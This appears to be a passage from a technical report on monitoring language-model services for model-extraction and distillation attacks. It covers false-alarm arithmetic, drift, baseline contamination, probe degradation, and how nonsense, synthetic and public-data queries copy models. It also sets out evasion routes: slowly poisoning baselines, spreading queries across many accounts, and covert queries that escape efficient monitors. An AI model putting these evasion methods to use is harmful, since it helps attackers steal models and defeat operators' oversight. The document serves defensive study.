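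An operator with plenty of traffic can use separate groups of queries to build the baseline and set the threshold. If data is scarce, the operator can use leave-one-out scoring instead, as in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*.

### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives a million queries, 1,000 of which belong to an attack, and the detector catches 950 of these. If its false positive rate is 12%, it also flags 119,880 of the 999,000 benign queries, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 999 false alarms, and about half of its alarms are real.

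In general, the share of alarms that are real, called the *precision*, is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of queries that are attacks, t is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. When π is small, the precision depends mostly on how f compares with π. A false positive rate of 1% sounds strict, but it is ten times the share of attacks in this example.

Ignoring how rare bad cases are when judging a monitor's alarms is the *base-rate fallacy*. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen, guards against it by reporting precision, the share of alarms that are real, for a stated share of bad cases, 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor catches at least 75% of bad cases and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the models it tested met both criteria. A monitor that catches exactly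 75% would need a false positive rate of about 2.8% or less to qualify. If only one case in 1,000 were bad, the rate would have to be about 0.03% or less.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if most of its alarms are false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it produced 12.2 false alarms for every real one when attacks made up 2% of cases. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

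Precision also depends on the kind of benign traffic. When attacks made up 2% of cases, the same detector's precision was 11.7% if all the other cases were ordinary benign ones and 3.9% if they were all "hard negatives", which it flagged more often. A false positive rate measured on one company's traffic may therefore be a poor estimate for another company, especially one with many customers who run automated tests.

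### Counting windows and accounts

Suppose the million queries come from 1,000 accounts that send 1,000 each, and one account sends all the attack queries. If the operator flags whole accounts at a false positive rate of 12%, it flags about 120 harmless ones. Precision is still below 1%, because one account in 1,000 is an attacker, just as one query in 1,000 was an attack. But 120 accounts are few enough for people to review, unlike 119,880 queries.

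Precision improves only if the test works better on windows than on single queries. The last row of the table uses the rates that Liu and colleagues measured for windows with 5% attack queries. A million queries fill about 667 windows of 1,500. If the attacker's 1,000 queries make up 5% of each window they appear in, they are spread across about 13 windows.

| What the operator flags | False positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Precision |
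|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single queries | 12% | 95% | 119,880 | 950 | 0.8% |
| Single queries | 0.1% | 95% | 999 | 950 | 49% |
| Accounts, one of them an attacker | 12% | 95% | 120 | About 1 | 0.8% |
| Windows of 1,500 queries | 0.3% | 59% | 2 | 8 | 80% |

The last row rests on optimistic assumptions about both the attacker and the detector. If an attacker spreads the same 1,000 queries evenly over all 667 windows, each window contains only one or two of them, far too few for the test to detect.

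The number of false alarms also depends on how many tests the operator runs. At a 1% false positive rate, an operator who runs one test a week on all traffic together can expect a false alarm about every two years, while one who tests 100,000 accounts separately each week can expect 1,000 a week.

### Drift in real chat logs

All these figures depend on the false positive rate staying where the operator set it. Snigdha Chandan Khilar checked whether it does in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, using WildChat, a public log of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The first part of the study covers about a million messages over 56 weeks, from April 2023 to April 2024, and uses the last 24 weeks for testing. It treats internet addresses as accounts.

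Khilar set thresholds on early weeks of traffic, targeting a 1% false-alarm rate, but they raised an alarm in 12% of later weeks that contained no attack. This happened because some users in the later weeks were more extreme than any in the early weeks, and because the traffic as a whole gradually moved away from the fixed baseline, a change called *drift*.

An operator can try to keep the threshold valid through *rolling* calibration, which compares each new week with the few weeks before it and resets the threshold from recent weeks. Khilar took the baseline from the preceding four weeks and the threshold from the preceding eight, but the maximum mean discrepancy test still raised false alarms 11.6% of the time. Most of the other tests had rates between 2.9% and 14.2%. Only one, which scores a ratio within a single group of accounts, stayed near the target, at 0.7%.

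Liu and colleagues measured a rate of 0.3% with the same kind of test, but they used fixed datasets, which contain no drift. Drift probably explains most of the gap between the two studies, though differences in text encoders and batch sizes may explain some of it. Liu and colleagues warn that a fixed baseline can become outdated.

Larger windows make drift harder to handle. In a separate test with a target of 5%, Khilar compared windows of 100 accounts with windows of 500:

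| | 100 accounts | 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| Threshold from recent weeks | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Threshold and baseline both from recent weeks | 3.4% | 28.7% |

This is probably because a larger window averages out random variation but not drift. A window large enough to reveal a small share of attack queries can also reveal a small, harmless change in what people ask about.

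Khilar's tests used the text of the queries. Nobody knows how fast a baseline of hidden states would drift on the same traffic, but there is no reason to expect it to remain stable, because hidden states depend on the prompts.

### Resampling whole weeks

To set a threshold for a test on many accounts together, an operator needs to know how much normal weeks vary. A year has only 52 weeks, so an operator may want to create thousands of artificial ones by drawing accounts at random from the whole year.

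The artificial weeks contain too few bursts of similar prompts. Before a homework deadline, hundreds of students ask about the same problems in the same week, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts at once. Random drawing spreads those students across all the artificial weeks, so none of them shows the surge that a deadline causes.

Suppose each week has 1,000 accounts, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1. Each week, a shared event also moves every score up or down by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across weeks. In the artificial weeks, the average score has a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or 0.032, so a threshold that 1% of those weeks exceed is 0.074 above the mean. In real weeks, the shared event raises the standard deviation to √(0.001 + 0.01), or 0.105. The same threshold is only 0.7 of these standard deviations above the mean,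 so about 24% of harmless weeks exceed it.

Khilar found the same problem in a simulation with topic clusters and weekly trends. When the threshold came from redrawn accounts, one test raised false alarms 31% of the time and another raised them every time. When the threshold came from whole past windows, the full set of tests raised false alarms 0.6% of the time.

The operator should keep each past week intact and score it as if it were new, comparing week 20 with weeks 16 to 19, week 21 with weeks 17 to 20, and so on. The scores show how far an ordinary week lies from the four weeks before it, and the threshold has to allow for that difference.

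This leaves few independent observations. Khilar cut each of the 24 test weeks into 40 windows, 960 in all, and one detector raised no false alarms. Because windows from one week share the same events, only the weeks can be treated as independent. With 24 of them, the true false positive rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence, since 0.88²⁴ is about 5%. Treating all 960 windows as independent would put that limit at about 0.3%, which is too low. To rule out a rate above 1% at 95% confidence, an operator would need about 300 weeks without a false alarm, or nearly six years.

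Khilar later ran the finished detectors once on 17 new weeks of data. The detector that had raised no false alarms in 960 earlier windows had a false alarm rate of 1.9% on the new data, against a target of 1%. Khilar advises operators to plan for about twice the false alarm rate they aim for.

### Attacks already in the baseline

Recent traffic may contain unnoticed attack queries. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by adding attack queries to the baseline and recalculating the threshold. The table gives the percentage of windows flagged, from a single run on all 14 pairs of datasets.

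| Attack queries in the baseline | Benign windows | Windows with 5% attack queries | Windows with 10% attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 |
| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

If a share c of the baseline and a share ρ of the window are attack queries, and the rest of each comes from the same benign source, MMD² is proportional to (ρ − c)². The result therefore depends on how much the two shares differ, regardless of which is larger. The test flags almost no windows when the shares are equal, 57% to 63% when they differ by 5 percentage points, and 90% to 94% when they differ by 10. So with 5% attack queries in the baseline, the test flags most clean windows and passes almost all windows that also contain 5% attack queries. It still caught every window that came entirely from an attacker.

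Bashari and colleagues found that contamination had the opposite effect on false alarms. In their tests on single inputs, mostly images, it made the detector raise fewer alarms, both true and false. With a target of 1%, the average false positive rate over six image tasks fell to 0.8% when 1% of the reference data was contaminated, and to 0.4% when 5% was. A clean reference set would have roughly doubled the detection rate compared with the 5% contaminated one.

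The results differ because the contamination enters at different points. In Liu and colleagues' test, the threshold comes from comparing two contaminated batches. Both contain the same share of attack queries, so the threshold stays low while the baseline shifts. In Bashari and colleagues' test, the scores that determine the threshold include scores from attacks. If 50 of 1,000 scores come from attacks and most of those are high, the tenth-highest score, which sets a 1% threshold, probably comes from an attack. Only a more anomalous attack can then exceed the threshold.

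An attack that raises scores for a single week can also determine a 1% threshold on its own. Even a year of history offers little protection, because one week is 1.9% of it.

An attacker can do this deliberately by starting small and growing slowly, which network security researchers call the *boiling frog* attack. Khilar simulated campaigns that grew over the eight calibration weeks, and every detector tested caught far fewer of them than of campaigns that began abruptly. Khilar considers this the most serious threat the study found.

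### How often to update

Frequent updates to the baseline train the detector to treat an attack as normal, but drift causes more and more false alarms if updates are rare.

Suppose attack queries grow by one percentage point of traffic each week. By week 20 they make up 20%. An operator whose baseline covers the previous four weeks compares this with an average of 17.5%, a difference of only 2.5 points. The difference is the same in week 10 and week 30. Liu and colleagues' test caught only 31% of windows at a difference of 4 points. A baseline from before the attack would show the full 20 points, but also 20 weeks of harmless change.

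No update schedule avoids both problems. There are some partial remedies:

- Keep a frozen baseline and a frozen set of calibration scores next to the rolling ones, as Khilar recommends. The frozen copies restored some of the lost detection in one of Khilar's tests, but with a false positive rate of 5.2% instead of 1%. Someone also has to decide what it means when the two disagree. A test that looked for a growing gap between them caught only 3% of slow campaigns.
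- Track how the threshold itself moves. This costs almost nothing, but a rising threshold may only mean that a new group of customers has arrived.
- Wait before adding new traffic to the baseline, perhaps for two months, so that there is time to remove accounts that turn out to be attackers. The baseline is then always at least two months old.
- Build the baseline from customers the operator knows well. They are less likely to be attackers, but they may not resemble the rest, and new customers would look strange.
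- Have people check the highest scores in the calibration data and remove confirmed attacks. Bashari and colleagues did this with the 50 highest scores. With 3% contamination and a target of 1%, the false positive rate was 1%, and the detection rate was nearly as high as with clean data.

Checking is worth the effort, because automatically deleting the highest scores raised the false positive rate to 2.7% in the same test. Some of those scores belong to unusual but legitimate inputs, and removing them makes normal traffic look more uniform than it is. Checking 50 randomly chosen examples and using only the clean ones also failed, because the smallest possible p-value was then about 2%, so the detector could never raise an alarm at a target of 1%.

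For model extraction, the reviewers should look at whole windows or accounts, because they would probably judge most of the individual queries to be harmless. They will also miss an attack that scores too low to reach the top of the list.

### After a model update

A new system prompt (the instructions an operator puts before each conversation) makes the old baseline wrong, as a model update does, because the hidden states of later tokens depend on the prompt.

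Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how much model updates affect supervised probes. Duan trained probes for four tasks, such as recognising harmful requests, on two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models in 12 ways and tested the old probes on the new activations.

Probes degraded much more often after some types of update than others. *Quantization*, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases. *Fine-tuning*, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43% to 54% of cases and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.7. One kind of fine-tuning degraded probes most in the middle layers, which are otherwise a good place to record topics.

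AUROC also understates the loss at strict thresholds. Across all the updates, the AUROC of the harmful-request probes fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Model updates probably disrupt an unsupervised baseline more than a probe. A linear probe depends on a single direction in the activations, so changes in other directions don't affect it, while a distance score adds up changes in every direction. Suppose an update moves each of 4,096 activations by half a standard deviation. If the values are independent, a typical benign query's diagonal distance rises from 64 to about 72, well above the usual range of 62 to 66, and nearly every query would raise an alarm. The baseline may therefore need checking even after quantization.

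For each new version of the model, the operator has to recalculate everything that depends on activations: the averages, the spreads and covariances, any cluster centres, the kernel width and the threshold. The safest way is to replay stored prompts from past weeks through the new version before releasing it. The operator also has to score the later weeks again, in order, and measure the false positive rate on weeks not used to set the threshold.

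Duan tested a less demanding repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new versions, fits a matrix that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.7. For a distance score, the conversion would have to be accurate in thousands of directions, and any errors would add to the distance. An operator could try it as a stopgap, with a new threshold, while a full replay is running.

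Replaying old prompts can't show how customers will react to the new model. A version that writes better code may attract more programmers, and their queries will look unusual compared with a baseline recorded before the release. The operator should expect extra false alarms in the first few weeks and plan more time for review.

An operator that isn't allowed to store prompts can instead run the old and new model versions side by side on live traffic until the new one has a baseline. This roughly doubles the computation for every query that goes through both.

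## Separating random attack traffic from legitimate traffic

How well a detector can separate random attack traffic from legitimate traffic depends on where the attacker's queries come from. They may be noise or nonsense, random samples from public data, or samples that follow the distribution of real use. Noise is the easiest to recognise, but it often produces a poor copy of the model. Realistic queries produce the best copies and are individually indistinguishable from a customer's queries.

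### Why nonsense can copy a model

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied language services using only meaningless queries. Each service was a version of BERT, a language model from Google, adapted to one narrow task. The attacker sent strings of words drawn at random from Wikipedia's vocabulary and trained another copy of the public BERT on the answers. For reading comprehension, the attacker also made up a question by picking random words from the nonsense passage, putting a word such as "what" in front and adding a question mark.

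In a second version of the attack, the attacker took sentences and passages from Wikipedia but still garbled part of each query. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for reading comprehension, which is scored with partial credit for overlapping words.

| Task | Target | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia-based queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this review positive? | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
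| Does one sentence follow from another? | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Find the answer in a passage | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no about a passage | 76.1 | Training failed | 66.8 |

The attacker used as many queries as the target had training examples, between about 9,400 and 393,000. The most expensive attack used more queries than these and cost only about $500. The copy that answers yes-or-no questions is weaker than its score suggests, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%.

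The attack worked mainly because the attacker started with BERT, which was already trained on ordinary English text and only had to learn one task from the target's answers. When the researchers used a network without this pretraining, it scored at most 55.9 on reading comprehension after learning from the target's answers to random-word queries. The same network scored 79.5 when it learned from the target's answers to real questions.

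These experiments describe earlier attacks, not current distillation attacks. They don't show that random words could transfer a chatbot's ability to write or reason. Meaningful queries are probably a greater threat to the operator of a general-purpose model.

Noise is also a poor way to copy image classifiers. In *ActiveThief*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) sent 100,000 noise images to a ten-class classifier of small photographs. A copy trained on the responses agreed with the target on 10.6% of test images, about the same as guessing. When they used 120,000 public photographs instead, agreement was 85.0%. Random words also worked poorly against a classifier of news topics, giving 35.5% agreement compared with 90.1% for Wikipedia text. The target rarely gives some labels to noise, so the copy never learns to recognise those classes.

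### A classifier for fake queries

Nonsense queries should produce unusual activations, because their words don't combine into anything the model learned to process. Krishna and colleagues tested this on two of their target models. They trained a classifier on the target's final-layer activations and output scores to distinguish Wikipedia-based attack queries from real examples in the target's own data. If the classifier flagged a query, the service would return a random answer, which is useless for training a copy.

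They then tested the classifier on two kinds of nonsense queries that were not in its training data: random words, and real examples with their words shuffled. The table gives its accuracy in percent on each kind when mixed with genuine queries.

| Target's task | What the classifier used | Wikipedia-based | Random words | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Output scores | 90.7 | 91.2 | 82.3 |
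| Sentence pairs | Final layer | 99.2 | 99.1 | 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs | Both | 99.3 | 99.1 | 87.4 |
| Reading comprehension | Output scores | 81.5 | 84.7 | 82.0 |
| Reading comprehension | Final layer | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Reading comprehension | Both | 98.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

The activations were clearly more informative than the outputs, which is some of the best evidence for recording a language model's internals. But the classifier is supervised, so the experiment doesn't show that a baseline built only from benign activations would do as well.

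The queries behind the "Wikipedia-based" column were also only partly natural text. For sentence pairs, the attacker made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first with random ones. For reading comprehension, the attacker paired a genuine passage with a jumbled question. The classifier therefore learned to separate garbled text from normal text, and an attacker who asks sensible questions about Wikipedia passages might well evade it.

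Krishna and colleagues also tried a target that could decline to answer, trained on questions of which a third had no answer in the passage. The target marked 97.2% of the random-word queries and 78.6% of the Wikipedia-based ones as unanswerable. On answerable questions, the target scored 82.1, the copy trained on Wikipedia-based queries scored 67.6, and the copy trained on random-word queries scored 26.6. An attacker can easily spot this defence and can discard most of the unanswered queries before training.

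The researchers warned against using such a classifier where customers might send valid queries from an unfamiliar field. They recommended it only for tasks where attackers would struggle to collect real queries. They also expected that an attacker who knew about the classifier could write nonsense that fooled it.

### Synthetic images that PRADA missed

An attacker can start with noise and improve it. Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *ES Attack*, did this against image classifiers, with no data from the target's field:

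1. Send random noise to the target and train a first substitute on the answers.
2. Choose some labels at random, and adjust a new set of noise images until the substitute assigns those labels to them.
3. Send the adjusted images to the target, train the substitute on the answers, and go back to step 2.

People can't recognise anything in the resulting images, but a copy trained on them reached 84.6% accuracy on the ten-class photographs. The target reached 91.1%, a copy trained on other public images reached 48.7%, and one trained on plain noise reached 11.7%.

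Yuan and colleagues ran PRADA, which looks for unnatural distances between queries, on 300,000 synthetic images from the first five rounds of an attack on a digit classifier. It flagged none of them. The researchers believe this is because the images start as normally distributed noise, which makes the distances between them too small for PRADA to detect. PRADA also took about 33 hours to process the images.

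In the second-to-last layer of the target model, the Fréchet distance from the activations for the training digits was 500 for plain noise, 275 for public images of Japanese characters and 258 for the synthetic images. These distances suggest that plain noise is easy to separate, and that optimising the synthetic images moves them closer to the training digits. However, Yuan and colleagues don't report the distance for fresh images of real digits, which a defender would need to set a threshold.

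Newer detectors do better on this kind of traffic. FDINet caught nearly all attacks that used computer-generated images, and VarDetect caught attackers who sent noise.

Even a simple count of queries would help. The researchers estimate that the attack takes about 120 million queries for digits, costing $30,000, and 750 million for the photographs, costing $187,500. An attacker without suitable data has to compensate by sending many queries, which are hard to hide in a single account.

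### Samples picked at random from public data

Public photographs and text make much better queries than noise because they resemble the inputs that models learn from. They don't have to match the target's task. A random selection is nearly as good as a careful one. With 30,000 queries, Pal and colleagues found that the best method of using the substitute to pick informative items beat random selection by only 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points on the six tasks.

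PRADA detected an older attack, which alters its images, within 210 to 710 queries on three image tasks. In 30,000 queries, it didn't detect an attack that uses unaltered public photographs, which carry no trace of manipulation.

D-ADD and VarDetect catch most such attacks on narrow-purpose image classifiers. But an encyclopedia paragraph is ordinary input for a general-purpose language model. The activations it produces should differ only slightly from the baseline, mostly in how often certain topics and styles occur.

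Liu and colleagues found that a single query of this kind stands out little. Before adapting earlier detectors to windows, they tested the original versions on the extraction queries. DATE, which looks for odd wording, had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing. The Mahalanobis distance between text embeddings had an AUROC of 0.701. PRADA raised alarms on 49.0% of attackers' streams and 51.6% of benign users' streams.

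Comparing whole windows worked much better, but Wikipedia-based queries were still the hardest to detect when they made up a small share of the traffic, because they resemble benign text. Attackers who wrapped every question in the same template, or asked only about medicine, were easier to catch. A detection rate measured on templated attacks may therefore not hold for attackers who vary their prompts.

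Recording activations might help with public text, though the evidence is indirect. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) modified target models to give false but plausible answers whenever the original model's confidence was low. They meant this as a benchmark of how much attackers rely on answers to unfamiliar inputs, not as a defence. It hampered attackers less when they sent Wikipedia sentences or random words to a model that judges sentence pairs, which the researchers attribute to these queries' similarity to real ones. Krishna and colleagues' classifier recognised such queries on the same task with 99% accuracy. Its advantage over the confidence check probably comes partly from the labels it had and partly from the final-layer activations, since a classifier that used only the outputs was about 91% accurate.

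### Samples that follow real use

The best queries for copying a model resemble the inputs it was built for. Shafran and colleagues gave an attacker a random subset of the target's training inputs, without the labels. With 10% of them, the copy of the sentence-pair model reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for the target. With half of them, it reached 81.9%, and adding queries from other sources then improved it by at most 0.6 points.

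They conclude that extraction is often not worthwhile. Copies trained on the true labels performed about as well as those trained on the target's answers, so the target served only as a labelling service. An attacker who already has realistic inputs could pay people to label them instead.

This argument is convincing for a classifier, where a label is one word, but weaker for a language model, where the "label" may be a working program or an explanation that would take an expert an hour to write. Realistic prompts are also easier to get than a company's private training images. Public chat logs contain many of them, and someone who runs an app on top of the model can collect them from the app's users.

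If the attacker's prompts have the same distribution as the customers' prompts, the activations they produce do too, and no anomaly score for single queries can separate them. The operator has to look for differences in how queries occur together in a stream.

### Unusual but legitimate users

Treating every unusual account as an attacker would mostly flag harmless users. Customers misspell words and paste half-finished text. Developers send "test test 123" hundreds of times or fill their load tests with random words. Some people write in languages that are rare in the baseline, and others find uses for the model that nobody expected.

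Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, and a detector flags those whose activations lie far from the baseline. The shares in this example are invented:

| Accounts | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 95,960 | 0.5% | 480 |
| Developers running tests | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |
| Customers writing in rare languages | 1,500 | 50% | 750 |
| Customers with a new use | 500 | 70% | 350 |
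| Attackers sending nonsense | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Attackers sending public text | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| All accounts | 100,000 | 2.8% | 2,796 |

Only 16 of the 2,796 flagged accounts belong to attackers. Developers, speakers of rare languages and customers with new uses account for 82% of the alarms, although they are 4% of all accounts. The overall false positive rate is 2.8%, but someone who writes in a rare language is 100 times as likely as an ordinary customer to be flagged.

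A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the attackers who send public text are closer to the baseline than most of the unusual customers and would be among the first to drop off the list.

Separate baselines for known groups would help more. An operator could compare Swahili queries with earlier Swahili queries, and test scripts with other test scripts. This requires enough earlier examples of each group, which new uses don't have. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation doesn't cover all languages, multi-turn conversations or queries that involve tools, so their low false positive rate may not hold for customers who send such queries.

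Load tests are a special case, because a harmless developer and an attacker may send the same random words. The operator could avoid having to tell them apart by offering a free test address that returns canned replies at a realistic speed. Developers would lose nothing by using it, and the replies would be worthless for training a copy of the model. Heavy nonsense traffic to the real model would then be more suspicious.

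### The limit on any test

The overlap between customers' and attackers' queries limits every detector, however well designed. The limit follows from a short argument:

1. Let P(x) be the probability that a benign query is x, and Q(x) the probability that an attack query is x.
2. A test amounts to a set A of queries that it flags. Its false positive rate is P(A), the total probability of A among benign queries, and its detection rate is Q(A).
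3. The detection rate minus the false positive rate is therefore the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over all queries in A.
4. This sum is largest if A contains exactly those queries that are more likely to come from an attacker, because every other query would add zero or a negative number.
5. The largest possible value is called the *total variation distance* between P and Q. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the positive and negative differences are equal in total, and the distance is half the sum of all the differences regardless of sign:

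detection rate − false positive rate ≤ ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose there are only four kinds of query:

| Kind of query | Customers | Attacker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40% | 20% | −20 |
| Help with writing | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| Factual questions | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Summaries | 10% | 30% | +20 |

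The absolute differences add up to 60 percentage points, so the total variation distance is half that, or 30%. A test that flags factual questions and summaries reaches this limit, with a detection rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 30%.

At strict thresholds, the achievable detection rate can be far below the limit. With a false positive rate of 1%, the formula allows a detection rate of up to 31%. But the summary that most strongly indicates an attack is only three times as common among attack queries as among benign ones. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the operator can at best flag a random tenth of the queries with that summary, which catches 3% of attack queries.

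### What activations can add

Recording activations can't raise this limit. The model computes activations from the query, so any rule for flagging activations is also a rule for flagging queries, and the argument above covers all such rules. Activations recorded while the model writes its answer also depend on the random choice of words, but that choice follows the same procedure for everyone, so it adds no difference between customers and attackers.

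A poor choice of what to record can even lower the limit. In the example, if the recorded statistic has the same value for code and summary queries, they merge into one kind of query that makes up 50% of both distributions, and the total variation distance falls from 30% to 10%.

Activations are useful because a real operator cannot list every possible prompt with its probability and has to work from a few thousand examples. A difference spread over many words and phrasings may be almost invisible in the text but appear as a shift in a few activations. For example, the difference between Krishna and colleagues' fake queries and legitimate ones was much easier to find in the final layer than in the outputs.

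Information from outside the query can raise the limit. Liu and colleagues suggest adding timestamps, account details and caps on how fast an account can send requests. Two accounts that send identical prompts may still send them at different times.

Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper bounds on detection for a related problem, in which monitors compare each query's features with those of earlier queries to detect attackers searching for adversarial inputs. As in the argument above, the bounds relate the detection rate to the false positive rate.

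### What longer streams change

For a test on windows, P and Q are the distributions of whole windows, and the distance between these can be much larger. If the queries in a window are independent, the distance for n queries is at least

1 − (Σ √(P(x)Q(x)))ⁿ

In the example with four kinds of query, the sum is 0.946. The distance is therefore at least 43% for 10 queries and at least 99.6% for 100, so a test that is weak with one query can be almost perfect with 100.

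If P and Q are identical and the queries are independent, the distance remains zero for a stream of any length. Customers' queries aren't independent, though, so an attacker who imitates the service's traffic as a whole can still be detected.

Suppose a service has ten equally common topics, and each customer asks about only one. An attacker sends a random sample of everyone's prompts. Any single prompt from the attacker has the same distribution as a benign one, but two prompts from the same customer always share a topic, while two from the attacker differ in topic 90% of the time. A test that compares two prompts from each account and flags those with different topics therefore detects the attacker 90% of the time, with no false positives.

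A comparison with the overall baseline would miss this attacker. The account would get a suspiciously low anomaly score, because its traffic mix matches the baseline better than any real customer's does. An operator should therefore also measure how varied an account's traffic is and compare that with other accounts of the same size.

In real traffic, an app that forwards requests from thousands of people through one account sends queries just as varied as the attacker's. If 2% of customers run such apps, the test's false positive rate rises to 1.8%. With one attacker per 1,000 accounts, only about one alarm in 21 would be real.

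### Attacks that hide from every efficient test

The total variation distance measures how well a defender with unlimited computing time could tell attack traffic from legitimate traffic. A real defender may miss even a large difference because finding it would take too long. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) proves that some attackers can exploit this limit.

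The paper calls a defence *observational* if it tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. It defines two properties that such a defence should have:

- *Completeness* means that benign clients can use the model freely.
- *Soundness* means that the defence catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model.

A defence with both properties could offer a mathematical guarantee against copying the model. Roughly, soundness would force an attacker to send queries that look like ordinary samples, so the attacker couldn't copy a model that is known to be hard to learn from such samples.

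The main theorem rules out any efficient observational defence that is sound and satisfies a basic form of completeness if the model can be written as a decision tree of moderate size (one that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs). A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, such as whether a patient is over 60.

The theorem assumes that a problem from cryptography, *learning parity with noise*, is hard to solve. Suppose someone secretly chooses some positions in a string of bits, say the first, third and fourth. For the string 10110, these positions contain 1, 1 and 1, an odd number of ones, so the answer is 1. If the number of ones were even, the answer would be 0. Given enough strings with correct answers, a computer can work out the secret positions quickly. If a fixed share of the answers is wrong at random, nobody knows a fast method. Karchmer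 assumes that the problem is hard even for algorithms that have far more than polynomial time.

The proof uses *covert learning*, which Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021. The attacker hides a secret pattern in queries that look random to any efficient observer, and uses the secret to interpret the model's answers. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and doesn't need to know how the defence works. Recording activations wouldn't help the defender against this attack, because a monitor computes them efficiently from the queries.

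*Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) gives a simpler example of learning in the open without revealing anything through the choice of queries. Its learner has to find a secret set of positions, as above, but none of the answers it receives are wrong. Using only its private source of information, the learner would need exponentially many queries. Public examples solve this problem, and because they are random, an observer who sees them can't infer what the learner is looking for.

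Karchmer's theorem has a narrow scope. Besides decision trees, the paper extends covert learning to functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, when each input varies independently. Words in a sentence don't vary independently, so the covert queries for such functions wouldn't resemble normal text.

The theorem rules out any efficient observational defence that is both complete and sound for every possible neural network, because a neural network can be built to compute a decision tree. It doesn't show that anyone can covertly copy a large neural network or a language model. For a particular language model, useful queries that pass as ordinary ones might be hard to find, and that difficulty could still protect it. The theorem also doesn't apply to defences that change the model's answers.

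### Defences that don't need unusual queries

Some defences change the answers so that they are less useful for training a copy. This avoids the problem of deciding who is an attacker. One of them, MISLEADER (2025), explicitly drops the assumption that attack queries look unusual. It treats protection as two nested training problems:

1. A simulated attacker trains a copy on the protected model's answers. Altered versions of ordinary training data stand in for the attacker's queries.
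2. The defender adjusts the protected model so that it remains accurate on benign inputs while the simulated copy gets worse.

The service then answers with a group of models of different designs, each trained to imitate the original, instead of a single model.

MISLEADER needs no baseline, threshold or reviewers, and it can't lock out a customer by mistake. Its main drawback is that everyone receives the altered answers. Liu and colleagues report the effect on accuracy of another defence of this kind, CAP, which changes a language model's outputs according to how widely a client's queries range. CAP lowered the accuracy of attackers' copies from 86–94% to 51–53%, while legitimate users got 79–88% accuracy.

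Answers can also be distorted only so far before they stop being useful to customers. A classifier can distort the probabilities it returns and still put the right label first, but an attacker can train a copy from the labels alone. On the sentence-pair task, Krishna and colleagues' copy lost only 0.7 points when it was trained this way. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, returning only the top label lowered the copies' accuracy by an average of 2.9 points. An attacker who sends realistic queries gets the same correct labels as a customer. A language model has less room to distort its answers, because the whole answer has to be right.

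## Streams spread over many accounts

An attacker who divides queries among many accounts can keep each account's stream too short for a reliable test. AI companies and US agencies reported several such campaigns in 2026.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They gained access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

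Anthropic says it identified the companies mainly from network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. The prompts also revealed the activity when viewed together, because variations on one harmless-looking request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). It accuses the same three companies, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies spread requests over several providers and automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs including accounts that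 run around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits, and coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts.

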